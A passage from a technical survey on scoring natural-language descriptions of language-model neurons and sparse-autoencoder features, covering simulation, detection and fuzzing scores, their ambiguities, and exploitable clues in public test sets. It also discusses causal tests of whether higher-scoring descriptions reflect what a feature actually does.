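One printed prompt for the description "color-related words" has GPT-3.5 pick out the words related to colour from a list of 20, apparently taken from the neuron's firings. GPT-3.5 picked "green", "brown", "silver", "white" and "blue". The other 15 included "north", "south", "san", "los", "narrow" and "big". Several of these are common in place names, as are some of the colours, so the neuron may respond to parts of names. A researcher who saw only the five colours would have no reason to suspect this.

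### "Specifically" and "related to"

Precision and recall also depend on how a reader interprets the wording. OpenAI's explainer described one neuron as "sentence-ending punctuation, specifically periods". Huang and colleagues point out that this could mean periods alone, or all sentence endings with periods as the main case. The first reading misses any firing on a question mark, while the second produces a false alarm on any question mark where the neuron is silent.

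"Related to" causes similar trouble, and more than 30 per cent of OpenAI's descriptions contain it. "Mentions of pizza and related food items" could cover pizza toppings, all Italian food or both. A simulator that had predicted activity on "mozzarella" will predict none if someone shortens the description to "mentions of pizza", even if they think they are removing only padding. The score could rise or fall, depending on whether the neuron fires on toppings and whether any appear in the test texts.

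Huang and colleagues suggest restricting descriptions to a less ambiguous subset of English or writing them in a formal language, such as a programming language. Either option would make it easier to distinguish a change in wording from a change in meaning, but people would need training to read the descriptions.

### Revising descriptions with counterexamples

To correct a description, Bills and colleagues had GPT-4 suggest possible counterexamples, measured the neuron's activations on them, and then had GPT-4 revise the description. For the description "the word 'stop'", GPT-4 might suggest "The bus will stop here". If the neuron did not activate on that sentence, GPT-4 could add the missing condition to the description.

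OpenAI's announcement reports that this procedure raised simulation scores, but it doesn't say by how much or whether the revised descriptions were narrower. Narrowing can't raise the score if the test texts contain no other uses of "stop", because the broad description already scores 1. The gains must have come from neurons whose original descriptions led to mistakes on the test texts. Some of those mistakes may have been missed firings, and rewriting a description could help for other reasons too.

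Counterexamples written by a model are better at exposing false alarms than missed firings. A model given the description "days of the week" can easily write sentences with days in them, but it is unlikely to write one with "on Facebook", a phrase the neuron also fires on. Finding that case requires searching text for the neuron's real firings, as in Huang and colleagues' recall test.

EleutherAI used the same idea in generation scoring, where a model writes ten texts that should activate the feature according to its description, and the score is the number that do. In a test of 300 descriptions of features from a GPT-2 SAE, a significant fraction failed to produce activating texts. Some of those descriptions may have left out a necessary context, but some failures may also have come from the model that wrote the texts. A description that is too narrow can still get a perfect score. If a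 feature activates on both "don't stop" and "can't stop", a description that mentions only "don't stop" still leads to texts that all activate it.

### How far detection and fuzzing agree with simulation

Detection and fuzzing take less compute than simulation, so researchers can test each description on more texts. Paulo and colleagues used the extra texts to include weak activations. They split each feature's activations into ten equal groups by strength and took ten texts from each, along with 100 texts that did not activate the feature. They gave the scoring model, Llama 3.1 70B, five texts at a time in random order.

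They then compared the scores of 800 descriptions of features from four layers of Gemma 2 9B, and included two other scoring methods. *Embedding* scoring turns the description and the texts into lists of numbers and checks whether the description is more similar to the firing texts than to the silent ones. *Surprisal* scoring checks whether the description helps a language model predict the firing texts more than it helps with the silent ones.

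| Score | Rank correlation with simulation |
|---|---|
| Fuzzing | 0.75 |
| Detection | 0.44 |
| Embedding | 0.28 |
| Surprisal | 0.15 |

On a smaller set of 100 features, replacing Llama with Claude 3.5 Sonnet as the simulator raised the correlation of simulation scores with fuzzing scores from 0.69 to 0.75, and with detection scores from 0.31 to 0.38. Some of the disagreement between the scores therefore came from the weaker simulator. At least part of the rest comes from differences in what the tests measure, as two of the team's examples show.

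One feature was described as activating on verbs that link a subject to additional information, often in a formal tone. The description scored 0.90 on fuzzing but 0.43 on detection, which is below chance. The scoring model recognized marked verbs such as "is", but it could not identify which texts would activate the feature, because such verbs appear in all sorts of text. Detection can therefore reveal that a description is too broad when the cases it wrongly covers are common.

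The other description, which named web addresses with query parameters, scored 0.97 on fuzzing but 0.19 in simulation. The simulator had to predict which parts of an address would activate the feature, and the description did not specify them. The false alarms fell inside texts where the feature fires, which every simulation test includes. Naming the right part of the address would probably have raised the simulation score considerably, but the fuzzing score had almost no room to improve.

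None of these tests catches the "stop" error well. Paulo and colleagues explain that random silent texts are so varied that they rarely contain the token in question, which means they can't show whether a feature fires on a word everywhere or only in one context. Fuzzing has the same weakness. EleutherAI's version creates incorrectly marked texts by marking random silent tokens, so the mark will usually land on a word such as "the" and not on a "stop" that failed to activate the feature.

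### Broad and narrow descriptions of the same features

Paulo and colleagues also came close to testing breadth directly. For more than 500 features, they varied which texts they gave the explainer. It wrote shorter, more specific descriptions when they gave it only the texts on which the feature fired most strongly, and broader ones when the texts covered the whole range of firing strengths.

The narrower descriptions were better at rejecting texts where the feature was silent but worse at recognizing texts where it fired, especially when it fired weakly. Overall, they scored lower on both detection and fuzzing. The team did not report simulation scores for this comparison, but they note that the weakness would not have appeared if they had tested only on the strongest firings. Simulation tests usually choose their firing texts this way, so the narrower descriptions would have trailed by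 less in such a test and might even have scored higher.

Two printed examples show that the better choice varies from feature to feature:

| Feature | Texts the explainer saw | Description, in brief | Fuzzing | Detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | Strongest firings | A buffer that separates or protects things | 0.80 | 0.74 |
| First | Whole range | Separation in space or time, or "buff", "buffs" and "Buffy" | 0.95 | 0.93 |
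| Second | Strongest firings | Food, or events with food, often leftovers | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| Second | Whole range | Words near prepositions, articles and words for possession or quantity | 0.57 | 0.54 |

For the first feature, the broader description scored higher because the feature also fires on words that share only their first four letters with "buffer". That description still may not be quite right, and "words beginning with 'buff'" might fit just as well and would be much shorter.

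For the second feature, the narrower description scored higher. The explainer apparently missed the food theme among the weaker firings and described the grammar instead. Its description is broad but also covers a different subject, so the drop from 0.89 to 0.54 doesn't measure the effect of breadth alone. The team selected both examples to illustrate possible failures, so the examples don't show how often either failure happens.

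### Near misses

If random silent texts are too easy, researchers can choose harder ones. In *Revising and Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Feature Explanations*, Ma, Pfrommer and Sojoudi (2025) used similarity to find silent sentences that were near misses. They argue that existing descriptions of SAE features tend to be too broad and to ignore a feature's multiple meanings, and they report that their test exposed biases in existing methods.

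Their explainer also builds each description from separate components instead of a single phrase, and refines it by exploring a tree of possible revisions. Both changes improved the descriptions. Because the method changes the content as well as the format, the improvement can't be attributed to narrower wording alone.

EleutherAI also took near misses from texts that activate similar features. An SAE often divides one concept among several features with similar directions, so a good description should distinguish a feature from its nearest neighbours. When the texts that did not activate the feature were drawn from those that activated its ten nearest neighbours, balanced accuracy in detection fell from over 80 per cent to about chance.

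That result probably makes the descriptions look worse than they are. Similar features often fire on the same text, and the team did not remove those cases. Some texts counted as not activating the feature must therefore have activated it, and the scoring model would have lost points for correct answers.

Near-miss tests also exaggerate how often a description is wrong. Suppose a description covers 100 cases in a corpus and the feature fires on 95 of them, giving a precision of 95 per cent. If a test contains five of the firing cases and all five mistakes, precision in the test is only 50 per cent. Near-miss tests are useful for finding a missing condition and for comparing two wordings, but estimating precision in ordinary text would require weighting each near miss by how often it occurs there.

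### Features with several meanings

A description can be accurate about one meaning of a feature and omit the others. Zhang and Wang imagine a feature that fires on mentions of Socrates and of Los Angeles, which together make up about 0.01 per cent of tokens. The description "mentions of Socrates" has perfect precision, but its recall is only 50 per cent if the two meanings are equally common.

Zhang and Wang point out that a random sample of texts will probably contain neither meaning, which makes the description impossible to test. Using the strongest firings solves that problem, but it underrepresents one meaning if the other activates the feature more strongly. Suppose 18 of the 20 strongest fragments mention Socrates and two mention Los Angeles. An explainer that is given five of the 20 at random has a 55 per cent chance of getting only Socrates fragments. If that happens and a simulation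 test then uses five of the remaining 15, there is a 43 per cent chance that these also mention only Socrates, and a description that leaves out Los Angeles can then score a perfect 1. Even if one of the five mentions Los Angeles, the score falls only to about 0.89.

There are two ways to widen the description so that it covers both meanings, and they have very different effects. "Mentions of Socrates or Los Angeles" covers exactly the right cases. "Proper names" also covers both, but it adds a huge number of false alarms. If one token in 20 belongs to a proper name, the scores on a large corpus would be roughly as follows, assuming that the feature is either on or off:

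| Description | Precision | Recall | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mentions of Socrates | 100% | 50% | 0.71 |
| Mentions of Socrates or Los Angeles | 100% | 100% | 1.00 |
| Proper names | 0.2% | 100% | 0.04 |

An explainer limited to one short phrase may therefore do better to name a single meaning than to look for something all the examples share. But a reader who sees only "mentions of Socrates" will be misled when the feature fires on text about California.

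*Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM* (2025) allows several descriptions for each feature. It scores how well the descriptions fit and, separately, how many distinct meanings the feature seems to have. In the paper's benchmarks, its descriptions were more accurate than those from existing methods. Separate descriptions, like Ma and colleagues' components, let a researcher add a meaning without replacing a precise phrase with a vague one.

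The problem may be worst for the features that matter most. Zhang and Wang evaluated hundreds of SAEs and measured each feature's dominance, its share of the total activation on a given input. In the median SAE, the ten most frequently active features accounted for 7.8 per cent of the activation, although the SAEs had between 4,000 and 128,000 features. In some SAEs they accounted for over 30 per cent. The most dominant features were also systematically harder to interpret. An average score that gives every feature equal weight can therefore be high even when the descriptions of the most active features are poor.

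### Checks by people

People can make the same mistake as a simulator if they see only the examples that activate a neuron strongly. In earlier studies of image models, raters usually saw the pictures that activated a neuron most and judged how well a description fitted them. Oikarinen and colleagues point out that this measures only recall. If a neuron responds to dogs but not cats, the description "animals" fits every picture of a dog, so a rater who sees only dogs can't tell that the description is too broad.

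One study asked people whether a concept appeared in a picture, and estimated the correlation between the concept's presence and the neuron's activation over the whole dataset. With this method, a description also scores lower if it covers pictures that don't activate the neuron.

The raters had an error rate of 13 per cent, so if only one picture in 100 contains the concept, most "yes" answers will be mistakes. A majority vote doesn't fully solve this. If two of three raters answer "yes" and their errors are independent, the chance that the concept is present is only about 6 per cent. If all three answer "yes", it is about 75 per cent. Oikarinen and colleagues used these probabilities as the labels instead of a plain yes or no.

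This cut the number of ratings needed for a given accuracy to about a fifth. Together with the better choice of pictures, it lowered the cost of the main study from an estimated $108,000 to $720.

The main study compared descriptions from several methods on two image models. The weighted sums of concepts from the previous section performed best overall, ahead of recent methods that use language models to write descriptions. Their advantage therefore doesn't depend on having a model as the judge. The weighted sums also cover weaker activations, so the result suggests that covering more of a neuron's behaviour can raise the correlation even when the test counts false alarms properly. However, the study did not test this directly by narrowing or broadening individual descriptions.

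## Scores that need no description

Rewording a description can change only the part of a score that depends on the description. Scoring models also receive the test texts, and the software that prepares these texts can leave clues to the right answers. To measure how much these clues help, Chen scored test items from four public scoring systems with simple rules that did not use the descriptions. Three of the four systems had clues that such rules could use. In the largest set of stored tests, the rules did better than language models that were given the descriptions.

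### Clues in the marks and the cropping

Neuronpedia stores fuzzing tests for an SAE trained on GPT-2 small. Each test has 25 snippets of 17 tokens, with some tokens marked for the scoring model to judge. The tested feature fires in 20 of the snippets and does not fire in the other five.

In snippets where the feature fires, the software marks every token whose activation is at least 30 per cent of the snippet's highest. Silent snippets have no activations to go by, so the software marks a fixed number of tokens in each, equal to the average number of active tokens in the firing snippets, rounded up. That average includes tokens below the 30 per cent cut-off, so silent snippets get more marks than firing ones, 3.6 on average against 1.9.

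This makes it possible to pass the test by counting the marks in each snippet. The rule is to answer "yes" unless a snippet has exactly the number of marks that silent snippets get. For one feature, every firing snippet has one mark and every silent snippet has two, so the rule classifies all 25 snippets correctly. Across 500 random features and 1,001 stored tests, its balanced accuracy is 0.969. The language models that had read the descriptions, nearly always Gemini 2.0 Flash or Llama 3.1 70B, averaged 0.838.

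The counting rule has an unfair advantage because someone has to supply the number of marks that silent snippets get. Chen therefore tried a rule that uses only the marks in a test and answers "yes" when a snippet has fewer marks than the most heavily marked snippet. It scored 0.905. Because Chen had picked this rule after looking at the data, a second test applied it unchanged to 500 new features, where it scored 0.902 against 0.844 for the language models. On 27 tests of features from Gemma 2 2B, its lead could have been due to chance.

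The stored tests don't record which tokens were marked, so Chen rebuilt the marks from the published code. The rebuilt version reproduced the stored order of items in all 2,030 tests, which makes a serious error unlikely.

In simulation, the clue is a token's position in the snippet. Neuronpedia cuts each snippet around the feature's strongest activation, and in 91.3 per cent of firing snippets the peak is on the ninth of the 17 tokens. A rule that predicts 1 on the ninth token and 0 everywhere else has an average correlation of 0.732. Suppose a feature fires only on the ninth token, equally strongly each time, in 20 of 25 snippets. The rule then has 20 true positives, five false positives and no misses among 425 tokens, and the four-count formula gives 0.89. The rule scores lower on real features because their activations vary in strength and fall on other tokens too. On 49 of these features,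 the small open model Llama 3.1 8B scored 0.386 with the descriptions, about half the centre rule's 0.720.

Not every test has these clues. The stored Gemma tests use 127-token texts in which the peak can be anywhere, and the centre rule scores 0.003 on them. *SAEBench* (2025), a set of benchmarks for SAEs, uses unmarked texts, so there are no marks to count. But its test set for each feature contains ten random texts and four chosen for their activations. If the feature is silent on all ten random texts, answering "no" every time gives a plain accuracy of 71 per cent (ten of 14) without using the description.

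### Whether scoring models use the clues

A high score for a rule shows that the clue exists, but a language model may not notice it. Chen looked at firing snippets whose centre token had no mark. Gemini 2.0 Flash accepted them 24 percentage points less often than other firing snippets from the same test, so it may have used the centre clue. These snippets might be harder to judge, but Llama 3.1 70B accepted them only about four points less often, which is within chance variation. Neither model seems to have counted marks.

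Chen tested this more directly by giving each silent snippet the marks of a firing one, which removed the clues. The scores of the counting and centre rules fell to about 0.5, which is chance. Llama 3.1 70B, rerun on both versions, scored 0.861 with the original marks, and its score changed by only 0.001 with the new ones. Gemma 3 27B replaced Gemini 2.0 Flash, which Google had shut down. Its score rose by 0.028 with the new marks, but this rise is less reliable because it gave unusable answers to a quarter of the requests.

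A model trained on the stored snippets can learn to make its predictions without the description. Chen trained a small model to predict which tokens a feature fires on, and it scored 0.526 on new features. The same model trained without any descriptions scored 0.438, or 83 per cent of that. An inexpensive simulator trained on similar data could therefore be barely sensitive to wording.

Such a simulator would look very stable in a paraphrase experiment, because its score comes from the texts alone and would not change with the wording of the description. Van der Ben and colleagues could not have detected this by changing their test settings, since a clue present in every setting adds no variation between them.

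### Credit within texts and between texts

A simulator can earn part of its score by knowing which texts a feature fires in, even if it doesn't know which tokens. Chen separates this part from the rest with an exact formula:

$$r = r_w\sqrt{(1-\eta^2)(1-\hat\eta^2)} \;+\; r_b\,\eta\,\hat\eta .$$

The first term is the part of the score that comes from variation within texts. Here $r_w$ is the correlation over all tokens between the true activations and the predictions, after subtracting each one's average for that text. The second term is the part that comes from differences between texts, where $r_b$ is the correlation between the texts' true and predicted averages, weighted by text length. $\eta^2$ is the share of the variance in the true activations that comes from differences between texts, and $\hat\eta^2$ is the same share for the predictions.

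A topic label such as "texts about cooking" gives a simulator no basis for predicting a higher value on one token than another. If the simulator predicts the same number throughout each text, $\hat\eta$ is 1, the first term disappears, and the score can't exceed $\eta$. A token-level rule such as "the word 'salt'" can help predict differences within texts. It can also help predict some of the differences between texts, because "salt" appears more often in texts where the feature fires.

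A topic label can score higher when the feature fires on more of the tokens in texts about that topic. For example, suppose a feature fires at equal strength in five of ten 64-token texts. A perfect topic label scores 0.09 if the feature fires on one token in each of the five, and 0.58 if it fires on half the tokens in each. Adding the topic to a description can therefore raise the score only slightly for a feature that picks out single words, but may raise it a lot for one that stays active through whole passages.

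Stressing the topic can also lower a score. In the one-token case, suppose the simulator predicts 10 on the right token in each of the five firing texts and 0 on every other token, which earns a perfect 1. If a new wording mentions the topic and the simulator now predicts 1 on all the other tokens in those texts, the score falls to 0.86. If it predicts 3 on them, the score falls to 0.45, even though its prediction for the right token is still by far the highest.

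Chen applied this analysis to 400 GPT-2 XL neurons from OpenAI's 2023 release, using OpenAI's descriptions and test texts. One of the simulators was Jev, a commercial model that chooses among fixed answers instead of writing text. For each token, Jev chose among ten levels, from "nothing to do with the description" to the strongest possible instance of it, and the prediction was the average of the levels, weighted by their probabilities.

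| What makes the predictions | Average correlation |
|---|---|
| GPT-4, reading the description | 0.160 |
| Jev, reading the description | 0.197 |
| Jev, reading another neuron's description | 0.017 |
| A rule that predicts 1 throughout the five strongest texts and 0 in the rest | 0.227 |
| An oracle that knows each text's true average activation | 0.288 |

The oracle uses the true activations, so nobody could use it as a scoring method. Its 0.288 is the highest score that topic labels could get on these texts, and GPT-4 scored only 0.160 with full descriptions. These figures show that a score of 0.2 on such texts could come from a good topic label, a fair token-level rule or some of each. The rule in the row above works because OpenAI's files list the five strongest texts first. GPT-4 wasn't given that order, so the figures don't show that it ignored the descriptions.

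A description that correctly names the context deserves credit for predicting differences between texts, but simulators differ in how much they gain from this. Jev scored 0.037 higher than GPT-4 on the same descriptions, and 0.027 of that lead came from differences between texts. Jev had no lead (0.074 against 0.083) when Chen used rank correlation, which compares only the order of the predictions. Naming the topic could therefore raise the score more with one simulator than with another.

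A baseline can also predict some of a neuron's activity within a text without a description. Atkinson and Feucht report that the original OpenAI study compared its scores with those of a lookup table containing the neuron's average activation on each token. Such a table can predict that "stop" often makes a neuron fire, but it gives "stop" the same value in "don't stop" and "bus stop". A description that mentions the context should score higher than the table if the simulator uses the context.

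### Swapping in another feature's description

The simplest way to find out whether a score depends on the description is the shuffled-description control, which replaces a feature's description with one written for a different feature. To run it without the cropping clue, Chen built clean test sets for 49 features of the GPT-2 small SAE. Each set normally had ten 64-token windows of web text, five with a firing at a random position and five chosen at random. The centre rule scored 0.003 on these sets.

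| Simulator | Real description | Shuffled description | Features where the real one scored higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jev | 0.331 | 0.013 | 46 of 49 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.194 | 0.019 | 41 of 49 |

Nearly all of Jev's score therefore depended on having the right description. Most of it, 0.285, came from picking the right tokens within a window, and only 0.045 came from telling windows apart. TypeSafe AI, which makes Jev, has not disclosed Jev's design or training data. That data might include OpenAI's 2023 release, but memorization is unlikely to explain this result because the activations for the clean windows are new and an open model showed the same pattern.

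The control changes the subject of the description, which is a much bigger change than rewording it, so the difference of 0.318 shows roughly how much Jev gains from the right subject matter rather than from better wording. Paraphrasing typically changed scores by 0.12 in van der Ben and colleagues' experiment, which would be large compared with 0.318, although the two experiments used different simulators and features.

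A feature's description is less likely to outscore a shuffled one, taken from another feature, when the two features respond to similar things. Rogers, Lin and Brown (2026), in *Do VLAs Know They Will Fail?*, described SAE features of a model that controls a robot arm, then had another model use the descriptions to predict activations in video clips. Across 12 descriptions, the average AUC was 0.76 with the real description and 0.58 with the shuffled one. But a description about placing a book in a desk caddy scored 0.97, and the shuffled one scored 0.92. The real description was accurate, but other features in the same task also responded to moving the book. For another feature, the real description scored 0.42 and the shuffled one 0.95. Each of these scores has a margin of error of about 0.2, so single cases are weak evidence.

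Near-duplicates may be common. McCann (2026), in *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability*, examined 722 SAE features that experts had labelled by hand. The features had only 235 distinct labels, and 82 per cent of them shared a label with at least one other feature. The label "plural nouns" covered 101 features. Shared labels are probably less common among randomly chosen features, because the experts had labelled many from the same area of grammar. Some of the 101 also belong to different layers or models, which can easily represent the same concept.

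One of McCann's two proposed remedies, discrimination scoring, compares a feature with others that fire on similar texts. A model reads the feature's description and rates pairs of texts. In each pair, only the described feature fires on one text, and only one of the others fires on the other. The score is the share of pairs in which the described feature's text gets the higher rating. The description "plural nouns" would score about 0.5 against another plural-noun feature, while "plural nouns in algebra" could score much higher if the algebra condition is right. McCann didn't try this method on real features.

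The other remedy divides a description's detection score by the number of features with the same label. This takes no extra computation, but rewording a label can defeat it. Changing one of the 101 "plural nouns" labels to "nouns in the plural" would keep its meaning but make it unique, which would multiply its adjusted score by about 101.

### Choosing among descriptions of the same feature

Chen also compared alternative descriptions of the same feature, which comes closer to testing whether better wording improves the score. Neuronpedia has 105 descriptions for the 49 features, two for most and up to four for the rest. Jev scored all of them on the stored snippets and again on the clean windows, this time choosing between only two levels for each token.

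The same description scored best on both sets for 36 of the 49 features, compared with about 23 expected by chance. To check whether the other 13 reflected a real difference between the sets, Chen repeatedly split each set of texts into random halves. The best description differed between two halves of the same set for 25 per cent of features in one set and 31 per cent in the other. It differed between a half of the stored snippets and a half of the clean windows for 29 per cent. The kind of text therefore made no visible difference beyond the noise from having so few texts, and ten windows were too few to determine which description was best.

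Randomness in Jev's answers was probably not the main problem. When Jev scored the same descriptions and texts twice on the ten-level scale, few predictions matched exactly, but the two sets had a correlation of at least 0.995. Using more windows would probably help more than repeating the scoring.

Averages over all 49 features are less noisy. Descriptions by GPT-4o-mini scored higher than those by GPT-3.5 Turbo on both sets:

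| Test texts | Gap, two levels | Features where GPT-4o-mini scored higher | Gap, ten levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stored snippets | 0.098 | 32 of 49 | 0.079 |
| Clean windows | 0.062 | 30 of 49 | 0.058 |

The difference is in the same direction each time, but the evidence is weak. If the explainers were equally good, one of them would still win on at least 30 of 49 features about 15 per cent of the time. The result for the stored snippets would be significant by itself, but not after correcting for the number of tests in the paper.

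On the ten-level scale, Jev's average score was 31 per cent lower on the clean windows than on the stored snippets, and the gap between the explainers was 27 per cent smaller. The gap may have shrunk along with the scores, so the larger gap on the snippets is not necessarily due to their clues. The gap is also only about a fifth as large as the difference between a real and a shuffled description. The two explainers chose their own content as well as their own words, so changing only the wording may have a smaller effect on average.

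The stored snippets and clean windows differed in length as well as cropping. To separate the two, Chen cut the same firings from 43 features in four ways and scored the same descriptions on each version:

| Position of the strongest firing | 17 tokens | 64 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Centre | 0.462 | 0.380 |
| Random | 0.471 | 0.385 |

Shorter windows raised Jev's score by 0.084, while centring hardly mattered. Jev apparently didn't use the position clue, although a rule using it could have scored very well. Length probably matters because longer windows contain more silent tokens on which a simulator can make mistakes. A researcher who scores one wording on 17-token texts and another on 64-token texts could therefore see a gap as large as the one between the two explainers, even if the wordings were equally good.

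Higher scores on texts that contain clues would matter less if the features kept the same ranking, and Chen found no proof that the ranking changes. Jev's scores on the stored snippets had a rank correlation of 0.73 with its scores on the clean windows and 0.51 with the centre rule's scores. Chen then planted a centre clue in clean texts to check that the test could detect a change in ranking. The clue raised Jev's scores by 0.063 but barely reordered the features, so the check could not show whether the test would detect a real reordering.

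The same uncertainty applies to comparisons between SAEs. Paulo and colleagues had reported a fuzzing lead of 0.03 for a large SAE over a smaller one. Removing the mark clues changed the gap by only 0.004, but Llama 3.1 70B hadn't reproduced the published lead even with the clues in place. Researchers who want to compare SAEs rather than descriptions could avoid the wording problem by testing directly whether a feature's firing texts have something in common. Paulo and Belrose do this in *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations* (2025), for example by having a model pick out a text that doesn't belong. Separately, Heap, Lawson and colleagues found in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) that fuzzing scores are also similar for trained and randomized networks.

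### Four checks

Chen recommends four checks for anyone who publishes these scores:

1. Report the best description-free rule next to every score, using the same items. A score is evidence about a description only if it beats that rule with the real description and fails to beat it with a shuffled one.
2. Cut test windows at random positions, and include the special token that marks the beginning of a text when computing activations. Without that token, recomputed activations for the stored snippets had a median correlation of only 0.08 with Neuronpedia's. With it, the correlation was 0.98.
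3. Choose the marks on silent texts so that they follow the same pattern as the marks on firing texts. A rule that reads only the marks then does no better than chance.
4. Report the within-text part of every simulation score, so that readers can tell how much comes from finding the right tokens.

The first check is demanding, but the oracle is a stricter standard than that check's rules because it uses each text's true average, which the rules lack. On the GPT-2 XL neurons, neither GPT-4 nor Jev beat the oracle. On the clean windows, Jev scored 0.331 and the oracle 0.166, but even that lead was not significant after the correction for multiple tests.

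## Whether higher-scoring descriptions are truer of the mechanism

A simulation score measures how well a description predicts when a feature fires, not what the feature does to the model's output. To find that out, researchers have to change the feature's activation and see how the output changes.

Intervention experiments so far give little reason to think that a higher-scoring wording more accurately describes what a feature does. No published study seems to have compared simulation scores with a causal test across several wordings of one feature's description. In the closest comparisons, descriptions that matched a feature's inputs much better did not describe its effects any better.

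### Same firings, different claims

The full-stop neuron in Bills and colleagues' example could be described as "full stops, which the model uses to capitalize the next word" or "full stops, which the model counts to keep track of sentences". Both descriptions would get the same simulation score, but switching the neuron off could distinguish between them. If the neuron signals capitals, a capital letter should become less likely after a full stop. If it counts sentences, the model should instead get worse at tasks such as stopping after three sentences.

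A true statement about a feature's effect can lower the score. *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues, 2025) describes a feature that fires mainly in sentences about competition in business and finance. When the feature is amplified, the model writes about war, as in "trade war" or "bidding war". The description "promotes the word 'war'" correctly states this effect, but a simulator would probably predict activity on "war" and not on the business words before it. "Sentences about business competition" would probably score higher, although it leaves out the effect.

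### Putting the predictions back into the model

Ablation scoring, which Bills and colleagues proposed alongside the correlation, brings the model's output into the score. Atkinson and Feucht give the formula. It compares three runs of the subject model on the same texts:

1. Run the model normally and record its probabilities for the next token at every position.
2. Run it again, replacing the neuron's activations with the simulator's predictions.
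3. Run it once more, replacing every activation with the neuron's average.

The score is

$$1-\frac{\mathbb{E}_x\big[\mathrm{AvgJSD}\big(m(x,\,n=s(x))\,\|\,m(x)\big)\big]}{\mathbb{E}_x\big[\mathrm{AvgJSD}\big(m(x,\,n=\mu)\,\|\,m(x)\big)\big]}.$$

Here $m(x)$ stands for the model's probabilities on text $x$, $n$ for the neuron's activations, $s(x)$ for the simulator's predictions and $\mu$ for the neuron's average. AvgJSD is the average over tokens of the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which measures how far apart two sets of probabilities are. A perfect description scores 1, one that does no better than the average scores 0, and one that does worse scores below 0.

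Some changes in the simulator's predictions can affect the ablation score without affecting the correlation. If a wording made the simulator halve all its predictions, the correlation would stay the same, but the ablation score could fall unless someone rescaled the predictions afterwards. The ablation score also weights mistakes by their effect on the output, so a false alarm barely lowers the score on a token where the neuron has little effect.

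Bills and colleagues found the correlation score a reasonable proxy for ablation scoring. The two scores also agreed for the image models in *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons*. Weighted sums of concepts scored higher than single phrases on both, but even the weighted sums reproduced very little of what the neurons do.

Ablation scoring also doesn't check what a description says about a neuron's effects, because only the simulator's predictions go back into the model. The description "full stops" would score 1 whether the neuron signals capitals or counts sentences, and so would a description that named the wrong function.

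Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Partially Rewriting a Transformer in Natural Language*, extended the idea from one neuron to a whole set of features. They trained a transcoder, a relative of the SAE, to predict the output of the feedforward network in the sixth layer of Pythia-160M from its input. The transcoder had 32,768 features, with 32 active on any token. Llama 3 8B estimated each feature's activation on the last token of a text from the feature's description and the text. The researchers then replaced the true activations with these estimates.

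The result was about as bad as setting the transcoder's output to zero. The model predicted only as well as an early version of Pythia that had seen 10 to 15 per cent of its training data. The transcoder caused part of this loss, since even with the true activations the model performed like a version that had seen 25 per cent of the data.

Paulo and Belrose mainly blame descriptions that are not specific enough. On average, the simulator correctly rejected only about 80 per cent of the cases where a feature was inactive. With 32,768 features, that would mean about 6,500 false alarms on every token, compared with 32 real firings. They therefore adjusted the predictions to match the distribution of the true activations, which removed many false alarms but also some correct predictions.

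Even a simulator that rejected 99 per cent of the silent cases would produce more than 300 false alarms per token. Rejecting 99.9 per cent would remove nine-tenths of those but raise balanced accuracy by less than 0.005. A wording that adds a missing condition could therefore make a large difference to the rebuilt model and barely change a detection score.

Replacing the features with the highest detection scores hurt the model less than replacing the same number of random features. This may be because their descriptions were better, or because features that are easy to describe matter less to the model.

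### Swapping activations between prompts

Huang and colleagues tested the causal claim itself. Their procedure has four steps:

1. Choose a task that depends on the described concept and that the model always gets right, such as completing "The year after 2023 is".
2. Run the model on a second prompt, "The year after 2000 is", and record the neuron's activation.
3. Run the model on the original prompt, but set the neuron to the recorded activation and leave everything else alone.
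4. Check the answer. If the neuron carries the year, the model should now answer 2001 instead of 2024.

The share of prompt pairs that give the expected answer is the *interchange intervention accuracy*.

The team applied this to GPT-2 XL neuron descriptions that mentioned numbers, verbs, times or places, which made up 27 per cent of OpenAI's descriptions. The tasks included converting miles to kilometres, putting a verb into the past tense and naming a country's capital. Because a single neuron might have too little effect, the team swapped groups of neurons, ranging from 1 to 100 per cent of those available. They chose each group by OpenAI's descriptions and simulation scores, by how well a neuron's activations separated words for the concept from other words in the test prompts, or at random.

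On most tasks, editing the neurons with high-scoring descriptions changed the answer about as often as editing random neurons did. Numbers were the only exception, and even there, editing neurons chosen by their activations changed the answer far more often.

Swapping all the neurons in the first layer strongly affected the answers, and the 20 per cent of them with the best-matching activations accounted for 80 per cent of that effect. In later layers, the team had to swap several consecutive layers at once. They found no task in which swapping a single neuron was enough to change the answer, so the failure comes partly from describing neurons one at a time.

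Knowing when a neuron fires still helped to find causes. The most successful way of choosing neurons used only their activations, though it had the advantage of measuring them on the test prompts. The descriptions and their scores seem to have lost the information in those activations, which fits the same team's finding that high-scoring descriptions missed half of the tested firings. A failed swap is weaker evidence than a successful one, because the model might use the neuron for the same concept in a task that nobody tried.

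### Descriptions drawn from a feature's effects

If a description of inputs says little about effects, an obvious alternative is to write the description from the effects. Gur-Arieh and colleagues tried two ways of doing this. *Vocabulary projection* reads the effect from the model's weights:

$$w = W_U\,\mathrm{LayerNorm}(d_i).$$

Here $d_i$ is the direction the feature writes into the network, and $W_U$ is the matrix that converts the model's final internal state into a score for each possible next token. The highest entries of $w$ show which tokens the feature promotes, and the lowest show which it suppresses. *Token change* instead amplifies the feature on 32 random prompts and records the tokens whose scores change most. In both methods, GPT-4o mini writes a description from the list of tokens.

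The team compared these descriptions with ordinary ones, which an explainer writes from the texts that activate a feature most. They used two tests on SAE features from three models and neurons from a fourth:

- In the input test, Gemini 1.5 Pro reads the description and writes five sentences that should activate the feature and five that shouldn't. The description passes if the first group activates the feature more on average.
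- In the output test, the researchers amplify the feature while the model continues prompts such as "I think", and do the same for two random features. GPT-4o mini then picks which of the three sets of texts fits the description, so guessing would succeed a third of the time.

Each kind of description did better on the test that matched its source, often by 15 to 30 percentage points. The gap was smaller for Gemma 2 2B features in the residual stream, the running state that each layer adds to. Ordinary descriptions passed the output test for 49 per cent of these features, compared with 57 per cent for vocabulary projection and 55 per cent for token change.

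Combining both kinds of evidence usually gave the best results on both tests. A single description that an explainer wrote from all the raw evidence generally did better on the input test, while joining the separate descriptions together did better on the output test, even though both formats drew on the same evidence. The team suspects that the difference comes from how long and detailed the descriptions are, but they didn't test this.

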